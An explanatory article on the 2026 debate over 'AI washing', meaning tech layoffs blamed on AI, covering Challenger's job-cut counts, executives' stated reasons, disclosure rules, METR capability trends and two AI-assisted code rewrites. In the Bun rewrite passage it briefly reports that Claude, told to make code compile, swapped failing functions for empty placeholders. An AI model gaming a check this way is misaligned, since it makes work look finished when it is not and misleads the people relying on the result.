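# The "AI washing" debate over tech layoffs blamed on AI in 2026

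## What "AI washing" means and how the 2026 argument began

In the debate over layoffs, AI washing means blaming artificial intelligence for job cuts that a firm would have made anyway. The term came into wide use in early 2026, when Amazon, Block, Atlassian, Meta and other technology companies were cutting tens of thousands of jobs and many of these companies pointed to AI. Observers explained the cuts in three main ways. Some accepted that AI now let these firms do the same work with fewer people. Critics said AI was a convenient excuse for ordinary cost-cutting, often after years of hiring more staff than later demand justified. Others thought AI was an indirect cause, with firms cutting staff to pay for it or because managers expected it to do the work later.

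Employers blamed AI for more job cuts in 2026 than in 2025. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* (Rumage, 2026) cites the company's 2025 total of nearly 55,000 cuts for which employers named AI as the reason, or 4.5% of all cuts announced that year. By August 2026, that year's count had reached 112,000, The Irish Times (2026) reported, and in July AI was the reason employers gave most often for the fifth month in a row. The argument over AI washing is about how far these stated reasons may differ from the real ones.

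### Two senses of the term

The phrase is modeled on "greenwashing", which means making a business look kinder to the environment than it is. In its older sense, as Rumage explains, AI washing meant claiming that a company used artificial intelligence when it did not, or overstating how much it used. In the newer sense, a company is AI washing if it blames AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, even if it uses excellent AI tools every day.

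The senses of "AI washing" overlap when a firm announces that AI has taken over the work of departing staff but has no such system. The firm has then misdescribed both its technology and its reasons for the layoffs, and investors may have relied on what it said. David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell, warned in March 2026 that companies "can face serious repercussions" if financial regulators think they have misled shareholders (Bracewell, 2026).

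Writers also differ on whether the term implies bad faith. Rumage describes companies that blame AI "disingenuously", and Quartz reports a similar view among management experts, that firms want the cuts but not the blame for them. But an executive can sincerely attribute a layoff to AI and be mistaken. Evidence about budgets, staffing and software can test a charge of AI washing if the definition leaves out motive. Otherwise, critics must also show what the executive believed, which is much harder.

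### Altman's remark

People were already using "AI washing" to describe layoffs when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did so. On 10 February, Zillman (2026), in *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’*, applied the term to companies that kept cutting jobs while their profits rose. Nine days later, Fortune reported that Altman had used it while speaking to the broadcaster CNBC-TV18 at the India AI Impact Summit.

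In an interview quoted in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026), Altman said he did not know "the exact percentage" but thought some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". He said there was also "real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs". Altman expected more of this displacement and thought its effect would "begin to be palpable" within a few years, while new kinds of jobs also appeared (Capacity, 2026).

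Headlines mostly focused on the first half of Altman's remark. The remark is weak evidence of how common AI washing is, since Altman gave no figure. It is also hard to say which way his interests pointed. OpenAI gains if customers believe its products can replace labour, so his admission that some firms exaggerate carries a little extra weight. Rogelberg notes a similar argument from David Stout, the founder of the company WebAI, that technology founders predict mass displacement because they need to justify heavy investment in AI. But OpenAI also gains if the public does not blame AI for every layoff. Altman's words "would otherwise do" do provide a clear test for AI washing, which is whether a firm would have made the same layoffs without AI.

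### The cuts that set off the argument

Five announcements or reports, over about five months, gave critics most of their material:

- **October 2025:** Amazon said it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs, as Fortune (2025) reported on the 28th.
- **January 2026:** Amazon cut approximately 16,000 more roles, according to the message to staff that Amazon (2026) published.
- **26 February 2026:** Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, said it would cut 4,000 people, nearly half its staff.
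- **March 2026:** Atlassian, an Australian maker of workplace software, cut about 1,600 jobs, or 10% of its staff, in a message published by Atlassian (2026).
- **March 2026:** Reuters reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was planning to cut as much as 20% of its workforce.

The layoffs Meta actually announced in April were smaller, at about 10% of staff, or almost 8,000 people, according to *Is AI really to blame?* (Riemer, 2026).

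Amazon's explanation of its first round of layoffs left AI's role unclear, as later announcements also did. In its October letter to employees, the company called the current generation of AI the most transformative technology since the internet, and CRN's *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’* gave AI as the reason for the cuts. But on an earnings call that month, the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven", at least for the moment.

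Block's announcement drew the most suspicion. Its co-founder Jack Dorsey attributed an unusually deep cut to AI, at a company that had more than tripled its staff between 2019 and 2022. The Star's *Jack Dorsey’s 4,000 job cuts at Block arouse suspicions of AI-washing* (2026), a Bloomberg report from the start of March, recalls that days before the announcement, a newsletter by a small outfit called Citrini Research had described a scenario of mass unemployment and caused share prices to fall sharply. US companies had also announced more than 108,000 job cuts in January, the most for that month since 2009. This news primed readers both to fear AI and to suspect anyone who cited it. The day after Block's announcement, Bloomberg reissued an article from the previous November, Bloomberg Government's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI Is the Reason* (2025), which had found that the German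 airline Lufthansa and the Dutch bank ING cited AI as one of their reasons for planned cuts.

Several articles in March then examined how much of this to believe. The Bloomberg report examined whether Block's cut owed more to AI or to years of overstaffing. Rumage, writing for the technology site Built In on 2 March, asked how many of the previous year's layoffs AI had caused, and cited experts who thought most companies lacked systems that could replace workers. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, wrote the University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026), an essay for The Conversation dated 17 March. He accepted that automation played a part and asked more broadly what else might be driving the decisions. LeadDev's *The latest tech layoffs have all the hallmarks of AI washing* (2026) looked for deeper business problems behind the cuts at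 Block and Atlassian, and cited experts who expected firms to reverse some AI-driven cuts. Kali Hays at the BBC also covered the subject that month, as did two articles in Business Insider and one in Mint.

### Layoffs, attrition and the counterfactual

Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different events. In a layoff, an employer ends people's jobs for business reasons, not because of anything they did. In attrition, a firm shrinks more slowly by not replacing people who resign or retire. A hiring freeze, in which a firm stops recruiting for some or all posts, produces attrition as people continue to leave. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shed 40% of its workforce through a hiring freeze that it linked to AI, Rumage reports. Early-retirement packages fall between layoffs and attrition, reducing headcount without forcing anyone out. Microsoft announced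 such packages for about 7% of its US workforce in April 2026, according to Riemer.

A tally of announced layoffs misses the jobs that firms leave unfilled, which may well be where AI has its first effects. In a Resume.org survey of US hiring managers, cited by Rumage, only 9% said that AI had fully replaced certain roles, while 45% said that it had partly reduced the need for new hires. A company could therefore employ fewer people because of AI and still have no honest grounds for blaming AI for a particular round of layoffs.

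Judging a round of layoffs blamed on AI requires estimating what the firm would have done had AI not existed. Nobody can observe this directly, so the estimate has to rest on indirect evidence, such as how fast the firm had hired, whether it was cutting jobs before it had useful AI tools, and how its costs compared with its income.

Even with good evidence, timing and overlapping causes can make it hard to say whether AI caused a layoff. Dorsey's letter to staff, which The Star quotes, presented a choice between cutting "gradually over months or years" and acting at once. If a firm without AI would have removed the same jobs a year later, AI caused the cut when judged over one quarter but only changed its date when judged over two years. A claim about what a firm "would have done anyway" is therefore incomplete without a time period. A job cut can also have two sufficient causes. Suppose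 a firm was about to close a department and also had software able to do the department's work. The jobs would have gone either way, so on the counterfactual definition, blaming AI for the cuts is AI washing, even though the software could do the work.

### Replacement, funding and anticipatory cuts

AI can lead to job cuts even when it doesn't do the work of the people who are laid off. In the University of Sydney essay, Gal separates cuts that follow from higher productivity from cuts that help pay for AI. Cuts based on a forecast can be counted as a third kind.

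A *replacement cut* is a layoff of people whose work AI already does. For example, a company installs a system that answers billing questions, needs fewer agents as a result, and lays some off. Salesforce described its elimination of 4,000 customer support roles in 2025 this way, citing efficiency gains from its own AI product.

A *funding cut* frees money to spend on AI. The money may go on chips, data centres or specialist staff, and the people laid off may have done work that no AI system can do. Atlassian told its employees that it was cutting jobs "to self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales". Riemer reports that Meta's chief people officer, Janelle Gale, said the April layoffs would "offset the other investments we're making".

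An *anticipatory cut* is a job cut made because managers expect AI to do the work later. In his letter, Dorsey emphasized what AI was about to make possible more than the jobs it had already replaced, according to The Star. A survey of more than 1,000 executives, described by Rumage, suggests that such cuts are common. In that survey, 60% said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI efficiencies, while only 2% said they had made large reductions because of AI they had implemented.

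An ordinary cut is one that a firm would have made without AI, because it lost customers, closed a product, hired too many people or decided that it had too many managers. Amazon's explanation of its January layoffs, "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", describes an ordinary cut, though the company may have had other reasons.

These kinds of cuts should leave different evidence. After a replacement cut, a system that was already running before the staff left does their work. After a funding cut, spending on AI rises while the departed workers' tasks fall to colleagues or stop. In an anticipatory cut, staff leave before the technology arrives, and if the forecast proves wrong, the firm must rehire, outsource the work or do without it. An ordinary cut requires no change in the firm's use of AI.

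Companies often give several reasons for layoffs in the same announcement. Atlassian cited investment in AI, but also investment in sales and a faster path to profit. It said its approach was not "AI replaces people", but conceded that AI did change the number of roles it needed in certain areas. It did not say how many of the 1,600 job cuts were due to each reason.

### An invented example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a firm cuts 1,000 jobs and that an outsider can see exactly why each one went.

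| Kind of cut | Jobs | Would the job have gone without AI? | Does AI do the work when the person leaves? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Ordinary | 600 | Yes | No |
| Replacement | 100 | No | Yes |
| Funding (to pay for servers) | 200 | No | No |
| Anticipatory (based on a forecast) | 100 | No | Not yet |

The firm announces that it is cutting 1,000 jobs "because of AI". If that means AI already does the work, it applies to 100 jobs, or 10%. Also counting jobs cut to pay for servers raises the total to 300, or 30%. Adding jobs cut because the firm expects AI to do the work later brings it to 400, or 40%, which is the full counterfactual effect of AI on this round of layoffs. Counting only jobs cut because of AI's ability to do the work, now or later, leaves out the servers and gives 200, or 20%.

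The size of the exaggeration also depends on what the firm claims. "We cut these jobs because of AI" is false for 600 jobs under the counterfactual definition, while "AI now does the work of these 1,000 people" is false for 900. The market research firm Forrester, which Rumage quotes, is addressing the second kind of claim when it complains that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs have no "mature, vetted AI applications" ready to fill the roles. A critic who says AI had nothing to do with the layoffs is also wrong for 400 of the jobs. A tally of stated reasons will include all 1,000 cuts as AI-attributed if the firm names AI alone, or none if it calls the layoffs a restructuring.

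## How employers' stated reasons for job cuts changed

Many technology executives blamed their 2023 layoffs on the hiring of the previous few years. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told staff that January that the company had "hired for a different economic reality than the one we face today". Mark Zuckerberg called 2023 Meta's "year of efficiency", and in March, while removing layers of managers, wrote that "flatter is faster". Challenger, Gray & Christmas (2023) reported that US employers announced 102,943 job cuts in January 2023, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Observers mostly agreed with the executives' explanation, and Andrew Challenger, an executive at the firm, said the country was now "on the other side of the hiring frenzy of the pandemic years". In January 2024 Pichai warned Google's staff of more cuts, some aimed at "removing layers".

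None of these explanations relied on AI. A few companies were already boasting about AI's effect on labour, though usually not to explain a layoff. In 2024, Klarna said its AI assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs*.

### AI enters the layoff memo

By the middle of 2025, layoff memos at technology firms often mentioned AI. O'Brien (2025) collected several from the previous six months in the Associated Press report *Laying off workers because of AI is more of a fashionable excuse*. Carl Eschenbach, chief executive of the business software firm Workday, told employees in February that "increasing demand for AI" could bring the company "a new era of growth". Autodesk, which makes design software, cut 1,350 people that month, about 9% of its staff, partly to "accelerate investments" in AI. In May, George Kurtz of CrowdStrike,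 a cybersecurity company, announced a 5% cut and wrote that "AI flattens our hiring curve".

None of the executives says in these three quotations that software had taken over the work of the people leaving. Eschenbach was describing what customers wanted to buy. Autodesk wanted money for AI, so its cut was at least partly a way to fund that spending. Kurtz's remark about a hiring curve concerns people CrowdStrike would not need to recruit, which does little to explain why it had to dismiss people it already employed.

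Companies outside the United States also cited AI when cutting jobs. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, presented 12,000 layoffs as part of a shift that included "deploying AI at scale for our clients and ourselves". The Japanese parent of the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor also mentioned AI when it cut 1,300 jobs. O'Brien thought that such companies were partly trying to show investors that they were becoming more efficient. He also pointed out that ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, just as the pandemic hiring boom was ending, so a firm that shrank afterwards could plausibly blame either AI or the end of the boom.

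Some executives then became blunter. Marc Benioff of Salesforce explained the company's 2025 cut in support staff by saying "I need less heads". In early 2026, companies went further and presented AI as central to their reorganizations. Jack Dorsey's letter at Block is the best-known example. Companies were still doing so in May 2026, when the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut about 700 jobs and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, outlined plans to rebuild around smaller, "AI-native" teams.

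### The retreat of August 2026

By August, some leaders were taking care to say that AI was not replacing anyone. Axios quoted three of them:

- Kruti Patel Goyal, the chief executive of the online marketplace Etsy, said that month's 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI".
- Jack Conte, who runs Patreon, a site where fans pay artists and writers, said he had not cut 20% of staff out of a belief that AI could replace humans.
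- Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, said of 4,800 roles eliminated in July that they were "not being replaced by AI".

All three added that AI was changing how their companies worked or which skills they needed.

The denials differ in how much they rule out. Goyal denied that AI drove the cuts at all, which would rule out cuts made to fund AI or in anticipation of it, as well as cuts where AI replaced workers. Coleman denied only that AI was replacing workers, which a company could truthfully say even if it cut thousands of jobs to help pay for data centres. Conte's denial is about what he believes AI can do, and it also does not rule out cuts made to save money for other uses, including AI.

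Axios gives a plausible explanation for the change in wording. Investors' demand for proof that AI spending was paying off had encouraged executives to boast, but employees and the public heard the boasts too. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,287 people in mid-August, 61% of US adults thought AI would ultimately mean fewer economic opportunities for most people, while 21% expected more. Advisers were telling companies not to turn layoffs into an "AI victory lap". Andy Challenger said that being known for trying to replace employees with software could "taint a company". An Etsy spokesperson said the company had deliberately chosen its wording to say that it was not replacing people and that it now needed different skills.

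Evidence from three companies and some communications advisers is too limited to show how common the retreat was. The later denials are more modest than the earlier claims, but that doesn't make them more trustworthy. If executives cited AI in February to please investors, they may have denied its role in August to placate employees, so anyone who discounts the earlier statements as public relations has the same reason to doubt the later ones.

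### How Challenger builds its count

The most widely quoted measure of employers' stated reasons for job cuts is the monthly report by Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Challenger). Its staff collect job-cut announcements by employers based in the United States and total the jobs by industry, state and the reason given, but they do not check whether the reason is true. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), an article in Human Resources Director, a trade magazine for personnel managers, says the count reflects employers' reasons and "is not an independent measure of what drove each cut".

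Challenger first listed AI as a reason in its report on May 2023, when employers cited it for 3,900 cuts. Fox Business presented the employers' stated reason as an established cause in its headline, *AI cost nearly 4,000 people in the U.S. their jobs, report says*. Challenger's own wording has sometimes encouraged this reading. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) describes AI as "responsible for 54,836 announced layoff plans" in one sentence and as "cited" in the next. The figure also counts jobs, not plans. In October 2025, when employers announced 153,074 cuts, the firm tracked only about 450 separate plans, according to its *October Challenger Report*.

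Challenger's count of job cuts can include eliminated vacancies and early-retirement offers as well as layoffs. CME Group, a financial exchange operator, warns that Challenger's report does not distinguish layoffs from attrition, or short-term cuts from long-term ones, and that some announced cuts may never happen.

Challenger appears, from its published totals, to file each job cut under a single reason, even when an employer gives several. For November 2026, Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) adds the cuts blamed on AI to those blamed on market and economic conditions and gets 61% of the month's total, which is correct only if no cut appears in both groups. If so, a plan that a firm justifies by AI, high costs and weak sales is counted under only one of those reasons. Job cuts made to fund AI spending are especially hard to classify,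 because they could reasonably go under either AI or cost-cutting. In October 2025, the month of Amazon's first round of layoffs, employers blamed cost-cutting for 50,437 job cuts and AI came second, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025).

The AI category also combines different ways in which AI can lead to job cuts. Andy Challenger said in April 2026 that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles" was going to it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). His remark implies that the firm's AI figure includes jobs cut to pay for AI, but the published total does not separate these from jobs that software had taken over.

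### The series

The table gives Challenger's figures. The yearly numbers up to 2025 come from *GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026), a paper proposing a new index of economic welfare, and the monthly ones come from Challenger's reports and press accounts of them.

| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 (AI category from May) | 4,247 | 721,677 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 12,742 | 761,358 | 1.7% |
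| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

Job cuts attributed to AI have risen steeply since 2023, and the 2026 total up to November is 160% above that for the same months of 2025. AI's share of all job cuts rose from 4.5% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, partly because total cuts fell. In 2025 employers attributed 293,753 cuts to DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, and another 20,976 to its knock-on effects. Without those cuts, AI's share for 2025 would have been about 6%, which still leaves most of the increase.

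AI's run as the leading reason for job cuts from March to July can also mislead. In July, employers announced only 33,429 cuts for all reasons, the fewest in two years, according to that month's *Challenger Report* from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Over the next three months, they cited AI for only 8,688 cuts. Lichtenberg reports that by October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the most common reason for the year, cited for 130,531 cuts. In November, employers attributed more than 16 times as many cuts to AI as in October.

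### What the swing shows

The monthly count of job cuts employers attributed to AI fell by 97% between May and October, though AI systems did not become less capable. Firms can adopt technology in bursts and cut jobs many months after a capability arrives, so a monthly figure is little guide to AI's current abilities. The size of the swing also makes October's low figure weak evidence that AI had stopped affecting jobs.

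One explanation is that executives grew wary of citing AI because, by August, it made them look callous rather than modern, as it had in early 2026. The timing fits well, since the three quiet months began in August, when Axios was reporting the new caution. The economy may also have become a more believable reason. Market and economic conditions led the list of stated reasons in September, October and November.

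However, cuts not attributed to AI also fell, from about 58,400 in May to about 42,700 in October. If companies were merely relabelling the same cuts, this figure should have risen as the AI figure fell. Relabelling could still have happened on a large scale, but only if ordinary layoffs fell by even more at the same time. The simpler reading is that some large cuts blamed on AI in May had no equivalent in October.

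The other explanation is that a few big announcements dominate each month's figures. The history of the series supports this. The 3,900 cuts of May 2023 made up 92% of that year's AI-attributed cuts, so the remaining seven months produced fewer than 350. In December 2025, employers cited AI for 142 cuts, which raised the running total from 54,694 to 54,836. Nobody was yet saying that employers were retreating from AI as an explanation, and they cited it for 27,645 cuts in the next quarter. May 2026 was also exceptional for technology companies, which announced 38,242 cuts, according to CME Group, compared with 6,949 in November.

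The October total was only 1,265, so one company's layoffs could have changed it substantially. Adding Atlassian's 1,600 cuts from March would have more than doubled it, and adding Block's 4,000 from February would have quadrupled it.

These two explanations work together because Challenger classifies a large cut by the reason the employer gives. Amazon attributed its 16,000 January cuts to layers and bureaucracy. Challenger recorded only 12,304 AI-attributed cuts in January and February combined (the first-quarter figure minus March), so it cannot have put all of Amazon's cuts under AI. If Amazon had blamed AI in its letter, the total for those two months could have more than doubled without any additional job losses. The same applies in the other direction to Microsoft, whose 4,800 July cuts equaled more than half of all AI-attributed cuts from August to October.

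The count is a reasonable guide to whether large employers are willing to name AI as a reason for job cuts. It shows that they cited AI far more in 2026 than before, though with long interruptions. May and November account for 42% of the 2026 total, so any trend in the monthly figures depends heavily on a small number of companies and on what their communications staff chose to say.

### How November's total came about

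November's increase came largely from outside the technology industry. "AI was back in a big way in November after three quiet months," Andy Challenger said, adding that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing it. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the firm's own account of the month, lists 16,807 cuts in consumer products, the most for that industry since at least 2012, and 5,711 in insurance, the most ever recorded for that industry. Both totals include cuts made for any reason, so they do not show how many each industry blamed on AI. The insurer Allstate cited AI as a factor in its reductions.

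One company probably accounts for much of the November figure. On 19 November Procter & Gamble (P&G), the maker of Tide and Pampers, told investors that it would cut its product-supply workforce (roughly, factories and logistics) by 20% to 30% by 2030, but gave no number of jobs. Sellers (2026), in *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk*, estimated 10,000 to 15,000 positions from the company's annual report, which lists about 104,000 employees, 49% of them in manufacturing. An earlier company filing gives almost the same base, 52,000 employees in the affected areas across 35 countries, according to trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). On that base the plan would remove 10,400 to 15,600 jobs, not counting contractors, whom P&G also includes in its target.

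Challenger does not publish its entry for P&G, but its other totals strongly suggest that it recorded most or all of P&G's worldwide plan under Ohio in the month of the announcement. Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, led all states in November with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year before. Cuts in consumer products rose by a similar amount, from 2,304 to 16,807. According to a note in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026), Challenger assigns a cut to the place of the layoff or to the corporate headquarters, whichever the announcement gives.

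The plan was also probably counted under AI. Andy Challenger named consumer goods makers as a source of the AI figure, and insurance and technology cuts alone could not account for it. Even if all of those two industries' November cuts had been blamed on AI, they would fall more than 8,300 short of the 20,992 total.

If Challenger entered P&G's plan as between 10,400 and 15,600 job cuts, all attributed to AI, the plan would account for between half and three quarters of November's AI-attributed cuts. Without it, employers would have attributed between about 5,400 and 10,600 cuts to AI, or 9% to 16% of the remaining total instead of 28%. That would still be well above October. Many readers who saw that US employers had blamed AI for nearly 21,000 job cuts in November would have been surprised to learn that perhaps half or more were due over the next four years, many of them outside the United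 States.

P&G's reasons were also mixed. *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), a Dow Jones report carried by Morningstar, describes the cuts as part of an effort to lower supply-chain costs and mentions automation but not AI. Human Resources Director, however, lists AI among the company's reasons. Factory automation is much older than current AI systems, and a plan to automate warehouses and packing lines may rely on both. P&G also expected higher commodity costs to reduce its after-tax profit by about $1.4 billion in the 2027 financial year, and Sellers concludes that both automation and cost pressure appear to have contributed to the cuts. If Challenger does assign one reason per plan, its figures don't show this mix of reasons.

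P&G's plan is mostly an anticipatory cut. The company has set a target for 2030 and is still building the systems that are supposed to make it possible, so the replacement is not yet complete. It could also reach some of the target through attrition. The four-year deadline gives P&G time to retrain people. It also lets outsiders check the company's explanation by comparing how many people leave each year with how much of the automation is running, a check that Block's sudden cut did not allow.

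### What employers tell the authorities

Employers usually have more reason to be careful in a legal filing than in a memo, since a false statement to an authority can bring penalties. US federal law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but not to say whether AI was involved. In March 2025 New York added a checkbox to its own version of the notice, which employers can tick to show that "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Those who tick it are asked which technology.

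By early 2026, about a year later, no employer had ticked the box. Critics of AI washing can reasonably cite this, because it is hard to reconcile with how many companies were then praising AI in public. But there are at least three possible explanations. Firms may have exaggerated AI's role to investors and told New York the truth. They may have been honest with investors but avoided the box for fear of bad publicity or awkward questions from officials. Or they may have read the question narrowly. A company that lays off recruiters to pay for chips has not automated recruiting, so it could leave the box empty and still truthfully tell shareholders that AI was behind the cut.

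The question would be more useful if it asked separately about work that a system already does, spending on AI, and plans to automate later. An employer could then answer honestly without having to decide what "because of AI" means, and officials could compare the answer with the systems the company had.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. As introduced, the bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report regularly to the Department of Labor on jobs cut because of AI, as well as on hiring, retraining and posts they had decided not to fill. Reports on unfilled posts would fill a gap in Challenger's count, which includes such posts only when an employer announces that it is eliminating them. The department would still rely on each employer's own judgement of whether AI was the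 cause.

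## The case that AI lets firms work with fewer people

Jack Dorsey of Block is the best-known defender of the view that AI lets a company work with fewer people. In a February 2026 letter to shareholders, quoted by Banking Dive, he wrote that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company". He argued that a much smaller team using the tools Block was building could do more and better work, and said the company was "already seeing it internally". He added that the tools' abilities were "compounding faster every week".

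Dorsey wrote that "most companies are late" in realizing that AI lets them work with fewer people, and that the majority would make changes like Block's within a year, or by February 2027. A few large announcements account for much of the 2026 count of job cuts blamed on AI, so the count doesn't suggest that most companies had followed him.

### One large cut or many small ones

Dorsey also defended the speed of the cut. In Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* (2026), he said he chose to "be honest about where we are and act on it now" rather than cut gradually, and argued that "repeated rounds of cuts are destructive to morale". Fortune (2026) agreed about morale but warned that "big cuts can also be dumb cuts", citing Elon Musk, who fired many people at X and then hired some back. Kristina McElheran, a management researcher at the University of Toronto Scarborough,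 gave a different reason for acting at once. In the Bloomberg report carried by The Star, she said a firm sometimes has to do something "really big and irreversible" before employees, partners and customers understand that it has changed direction.

Block's earlier layoffs weaken the point about morale. Dorsey had already overseen at least two rounds of mass job cuts in the previous two years, according to Capital FM's *Tech CEOs suddenly love blaming AI for mass job cuts. Why?*, a BBC report from March 2026.

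Honesty also didn't require Dorsey to make the cuts at once. He could have told staff that he expected to need far fewer of them, and then let the company shrink through attrition. If AI had improved more slowly than he expected, Block would still have had the people it needed. Cutting at once is better only if the forecast is reliable enough to act on without waiting to see how fast AI improves, or if McElheran is right that gradual change can fail.

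### From faster tasks to fewer jobs

Others have seen signs of the productivity gains that Dorsey describes. Anne Hoecker, who leads the technology practice at the consultancy Bain, told the BBC that the change was partly in the story companies told, but that "we really are starting to see step changes in productivity". She said company leaders were finding that they could do the same amount of work with far fewer people. Terrence Rohan, a technology investor, said some of the companies he backs use code that is 25% to 75% AI-generated.

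For AI to reduce headcount in this way, five things have to happen:

1. AI speeds up individual tasks. The time it saves must exceed the time people spend giving it instructions, checking its work and fixing its mistakes.
2. A team's output per person rises. The faster tasks must take up a large share of the team's time, and work must not simply pile up at a slower stage, such as legal review.
3. Demand for that output grows more slowly than output per person. Otherwise the firm needs at least as many people as before.
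4. Layers of coordination become unnecessary. This requires that supervising AI takes less effort than supervising the people who used to do the work.
5. Headcount falls. The remaining staff must be able to cover what their colleagues did, and managers must choose a smaller payroll over other uses of the time saved.

Rohan's figures support only the first step. They measure how much of the code AI writes, not how much time it saves. Engineers also decide what to build, talk to users, review changes and deal with failures. Suppose they spend 40% of their time writing code. If AI doubles their coding speed, a week's work takes 80% of a week, and output per person rises by 25%. Even if coding took no time, output per person would rise by only 67%, just enough for a firm to cut 40% of its staff and produce as much as before.

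The claim that AI speeds up work is easiest to believe in software. The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit (and the Blame)* reports that J.P. Gownder, a Forrester analyst otherwise critical of AI washing, accepts that software development lends itself to the practice less than other work does, because AI can produce good code quickly. According to Finviz, Dorsey went further than software, saying that AI models had become "an order of magnitude" more capable and that Block could now apply them to most of the organization. But a payments company also employs people to handle fraud, regulation and customer complaints, and fast coding is not evidence that their work has become faster.

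The fourth step is removing layers of coordination. Block told shareholders in a letter that it aimed to flatten its structure and clarify who was accountable for what, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Smaller teams have less to coordinate, since ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while six people form 15. But any cut in team size has this effect, whether or not AI is the reason for it. Mark Zuckerberg was already removing managers at Meta in 2023 without citing AI.

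### What AI could do by late 2026

The best measurements of AI's progress at long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. By the time of the report, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization.

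A model with a 50% success rate can save a lot of labour if its results are quick to check. Suppose it attempts a task that would take an engineer 27 hours. The engineer spends three hours checking the result and does the whole task by hand if the model has failed. The engineer then spends 16.5 hours on average instead of 27, a saving of 39%. If the check takes 14 hours, the saving disappears.

AI models did worse in METR's tests on tasks where success is a matter of judgement, which are the hardest to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many management jobs consist largely of decisions that nobody can check quickly.

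The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their exact length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

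A larger doubt is whether test results carry over to ordinary company work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published about AI on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a general score of AI capability, which he concedes may not be the ideal measure. Even if he is off by a factor of ten, managers who treat a horizon of many hours as the length of job they can hand over to AI will cut too many people.

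### Two rewrites led by one engineer

Two 2026 software projects provide evidence from working products. In each, an engineer used AI to translate a large program into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. In May he had Anthropic's Claude translate its 535,496 lines of code into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the job would otherwise have taken a small team a year. As many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once, with at least two checking the work of each copy that wrote code. Sumner mostly watched the process and corrected it when it went wrong. At one point, when told to get the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. The reviewing copies did checks that colleagues would normally have done, which is some of the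 best evidence for the fourth step above.

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and included human review. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led most of it with support from a team. He estimated that it took about $120,000 of AI usage and three weeks of his own time, and thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026).

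Sumner and Toub both work for companies that sell the AI they used (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025), and the time savings depend on their own estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. But the finished programs are large and in use, so the gain would be big even if those estimates were several times too high.

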